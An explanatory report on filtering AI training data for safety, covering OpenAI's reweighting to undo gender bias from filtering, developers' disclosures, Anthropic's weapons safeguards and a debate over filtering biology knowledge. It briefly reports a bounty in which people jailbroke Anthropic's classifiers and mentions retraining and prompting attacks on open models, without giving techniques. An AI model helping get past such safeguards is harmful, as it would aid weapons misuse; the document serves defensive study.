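OpenAI tested the filters on two copies of GLIDE, an earlier image model. The filtered copy produced less explicit content but was also more biased. When asked for a picture of "a ceo", the unfiltered copy drew more men than women, and the filtered copy drew almost only men. A likely cause was that filtering had reduced the frequency of "woman" in the image captions by 14%, but of "man" by only 6%. OpenAI suspected that the original pictures showed women in sexual contexts more often, and that its classifiers might be biased as well.

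The company corrected this by giving some of the remaining images more weight in training. Suppose that a dataset has equal numbers of cats and dogs, and a filter removes half the cats and three quarters of the dogs. Counting every remaining dog twice restores the balance. To do the same without choosing categories by hand, OpenAI trained a classifier to guess whether an image x came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, and set the weight to

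P(unfiltered | x) / P(filtered | x)

If the classifier gives a probability of 0.8 that an image is from the unfiltered set, the image's weight is 0.8/0.2, or 4. With equal numbers of examples from each set, this ratio equals the image's frequency in the unfiltered data divided by its frequency in the filtered data. Multiplying the filtered frequency by the weight therefore restores the original frequency.

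OpenAI deliberately used a weak classifier to reweight the images that survived its filter. A weak classifier distinguishes only broad categories, such as pictures of women, so it gives extra weight to the harmless pictures in a category that lost many. A perfect classifier would identify exactly which images the filter removes and give all the surviving images the same weight, leaving the imbalance uncorrected. After reweighting, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were both within about 1% of their original values.

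The correction restores the balance of the original data, in which most pictures of chief executives may still show men. It also needs some images to survive the filter, so it could not bring back a group that had been removed entirely. According to its *DALL·E 3 System Card*, OpenAI made the filters less strict for the next version of the generator, enlarging the training set and reducing the bias against images of women. The system also relied on other safeguards, such as having ChatGPT refuse some requests.

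### What developers disclose

Few language model developers have published anything comparable. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed technical reports and found that descriptions of filtering had become vaguer over time. They list ten models, including GPT-4, Grok-2 and DeepSeek-V3, whose developers mention no filtering of harmful text. In the report on Gemma, Google mentions only "heuristics and model-based classifiers to remove harmful or low-quality content".

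According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company reused filters it had built for GPT-4o to filter the pretraining data of the open-weight models it released in August 2025 for harmful content, especially hazardous knowledge about biosecurity. A companion paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), adds that OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. Unlike filtering, halving a dataset removes harmless and harmful documents at the same rate.

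Outsiders can learn from these descriptions what the company tried to remove. Tests of the finished model can measure its knowledge of hazardous biology, but not how much more it would have had without the filter, or how much knowledge of ordinary biology it lost. A comparison with a matched, unfiltered model would show both, but training that model would be expensive. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips, which would cost about $8.4 million at the rate Maiwald and colleagues assumed. The smaller gpt-oss-20b took just over a tenth as many hours, so training an unfiltered copy would cost roughly $900,000.

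Anthropic's public descriptions are more general. In its system card for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, Anthropic writes that it used "several data cleaning and filtering methods", including deduplication and classification. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* describes the training data of the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 in almost the same words.

Opus 4 was the first model that Anthropic released under its stricter AI Safety Level 3 rules, which aim to stop people from using a model to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) lists the measures on which the company relies:

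- classifiers that block dangerous exchanges as they happen
- slower, more powerful classifiers that look for jailbreaks afterwards
- vetting of users who get access without the blocking
- rewards for people who report jailbreaks
- outside firms that watch for jailbreaks and leaked credentials
- plans for a rapid response

Anthropic did not list training-data filtering among the safeguards that met its standard, though it may still have filtered the data.

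Beam's developers removed sexual content and personal data. The *Beam Model Technical Report* leaves filters for individual harms to future work.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI removed cybersecurity data from the pretraining corpus and reinforcement learning tasks for its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro, while trying to keep general programming skill. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports the company's published figures. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures.

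The model's failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. But both stages of training had changed, so the comparison does not show how much the pretraining filter contributed. The filtered model still did better than its predecessor, Kimi K3, which could already attack poorly defended networks. In a test by the US standards institute NIST, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps. Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid releasing weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

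### The dispute over filtering weapons knowledge

In early 2026 Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, explained publicly why the company had not adopted training data filtering as its main protection against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic had found that removing only text directly about such weapons had a fairly small effect on what its models could do. Broader filtering gave mixed results, and Wei expected that making it work would require removing so much biology and chemistry that the models would become much less useful to scientists. Wei did agree that jailbreaks and stolen weights would matter little if a model lacked dangerous knowledge.

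Wei also expected filtering to become less effective as models do more research with tools instead of relying on what they learned in training. Anthropic had tried filtering that kind of data too, but this did not give it enough assurance. It preferred classifiers that screen conversations, because it can update them quickly when someone finds a new jailbreak. Wei did not rule out filtering out material with little beneficial use, such as research papers on how to control AI systems.

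Kyle O'Brien, first author on *Deep Ignorance*, replied that the field needed more evidence before it drew conclusions. Wei had given no figures. O'Brien asked how much hazardous knowledge the filters had removed compared with neighbouring knowledge, whether Anthropic had used a simple word list or several stages of filtering, and whether the tests were exam questions or practical tasks designed by experts. O'Brien also asked whether Anthropic had run these experiments or had extrapolated from simpler ones.

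According to O'Brien, the choice of replacement text also matters. In the work on *Deep Ignorance*, replacing flagged documents with extra general biology text prevented most of the damage to the model's knowledge of harmless biology. O'Brien proposed that a company train one base model on filtered data and then make two versions of it. Nearly all customers would get a general model that might know biology up to the first year of a doctorate. The company would train the second version on the removed text and offer it only to registered users, such as working biologists.

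The published experiments give each side some support. The modest effect Chen and colleagues found at Anthropic fits Wei's account, while O'Brien and colleagues brought a model close to chance on hazardous biology with little loss of general ability. Much of the disagreement may come from applying different standards. O'Brien's evidence came mainly from exam questions put to a small model without tools, while Wei wanted assurance about what a much stronger model could do with tools.

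Another participant claimed that Anthropic had filtered some weapons text from Opus 4's training data, hoping to keep the model below the threshold for the Level 3 rules, but that the model did not end up clearly below it. Anthropic's documents are consistent with the claim about the threshold, since the company applied the rules to models when it could not rule out that they had crossed it. The documents neither confirm nor contradict the claim about filtering.

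A more basic objection to filtering is that a model with tools could look up information that even a perfect filter had kept out of its training data. The developer would still need to train the model not to look it up, or monitor how the model is used. If either method worked perfectly, filtering would be unnecessary.

No such method is perfect, however. Anthropic invited people to break an earlier version of its classifiers by getting answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 who got past the classifiers on the first question, four succeeded on all eight, after an estimated 50 hours each on average. Filtering the training data could still limit what such a person gets out of the model, and screening is no alternative to it for open-weight models.

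By autumn 2026, O'Brien had become more pessimistic about open models and warned that some companies were treating filtering as a robust solution. Another researcher doubted that companies were doing so, having seen few developers of open models discuss filtering at all. O'Brien again pointed to attacks that use retraining or prompting, and expected even aggressive filtering to stop working eventually as models improve.

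O'Brien also regretted having been too optimistic in *Deep Ignorance*, and no longer believed that a model with a search tool adds little for a user who could search alone. By then, O'Brien was getting a great deal of help from AI agents with programming, a skill O'Brien already had. O'Brien now recommended that developers of open-weight models invest immediately in methods that stop a model both from learning dangerous material later and from reasoning about it when it appears in a prompt. O'Brien considered this an unsolved scientific problem that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to fix.
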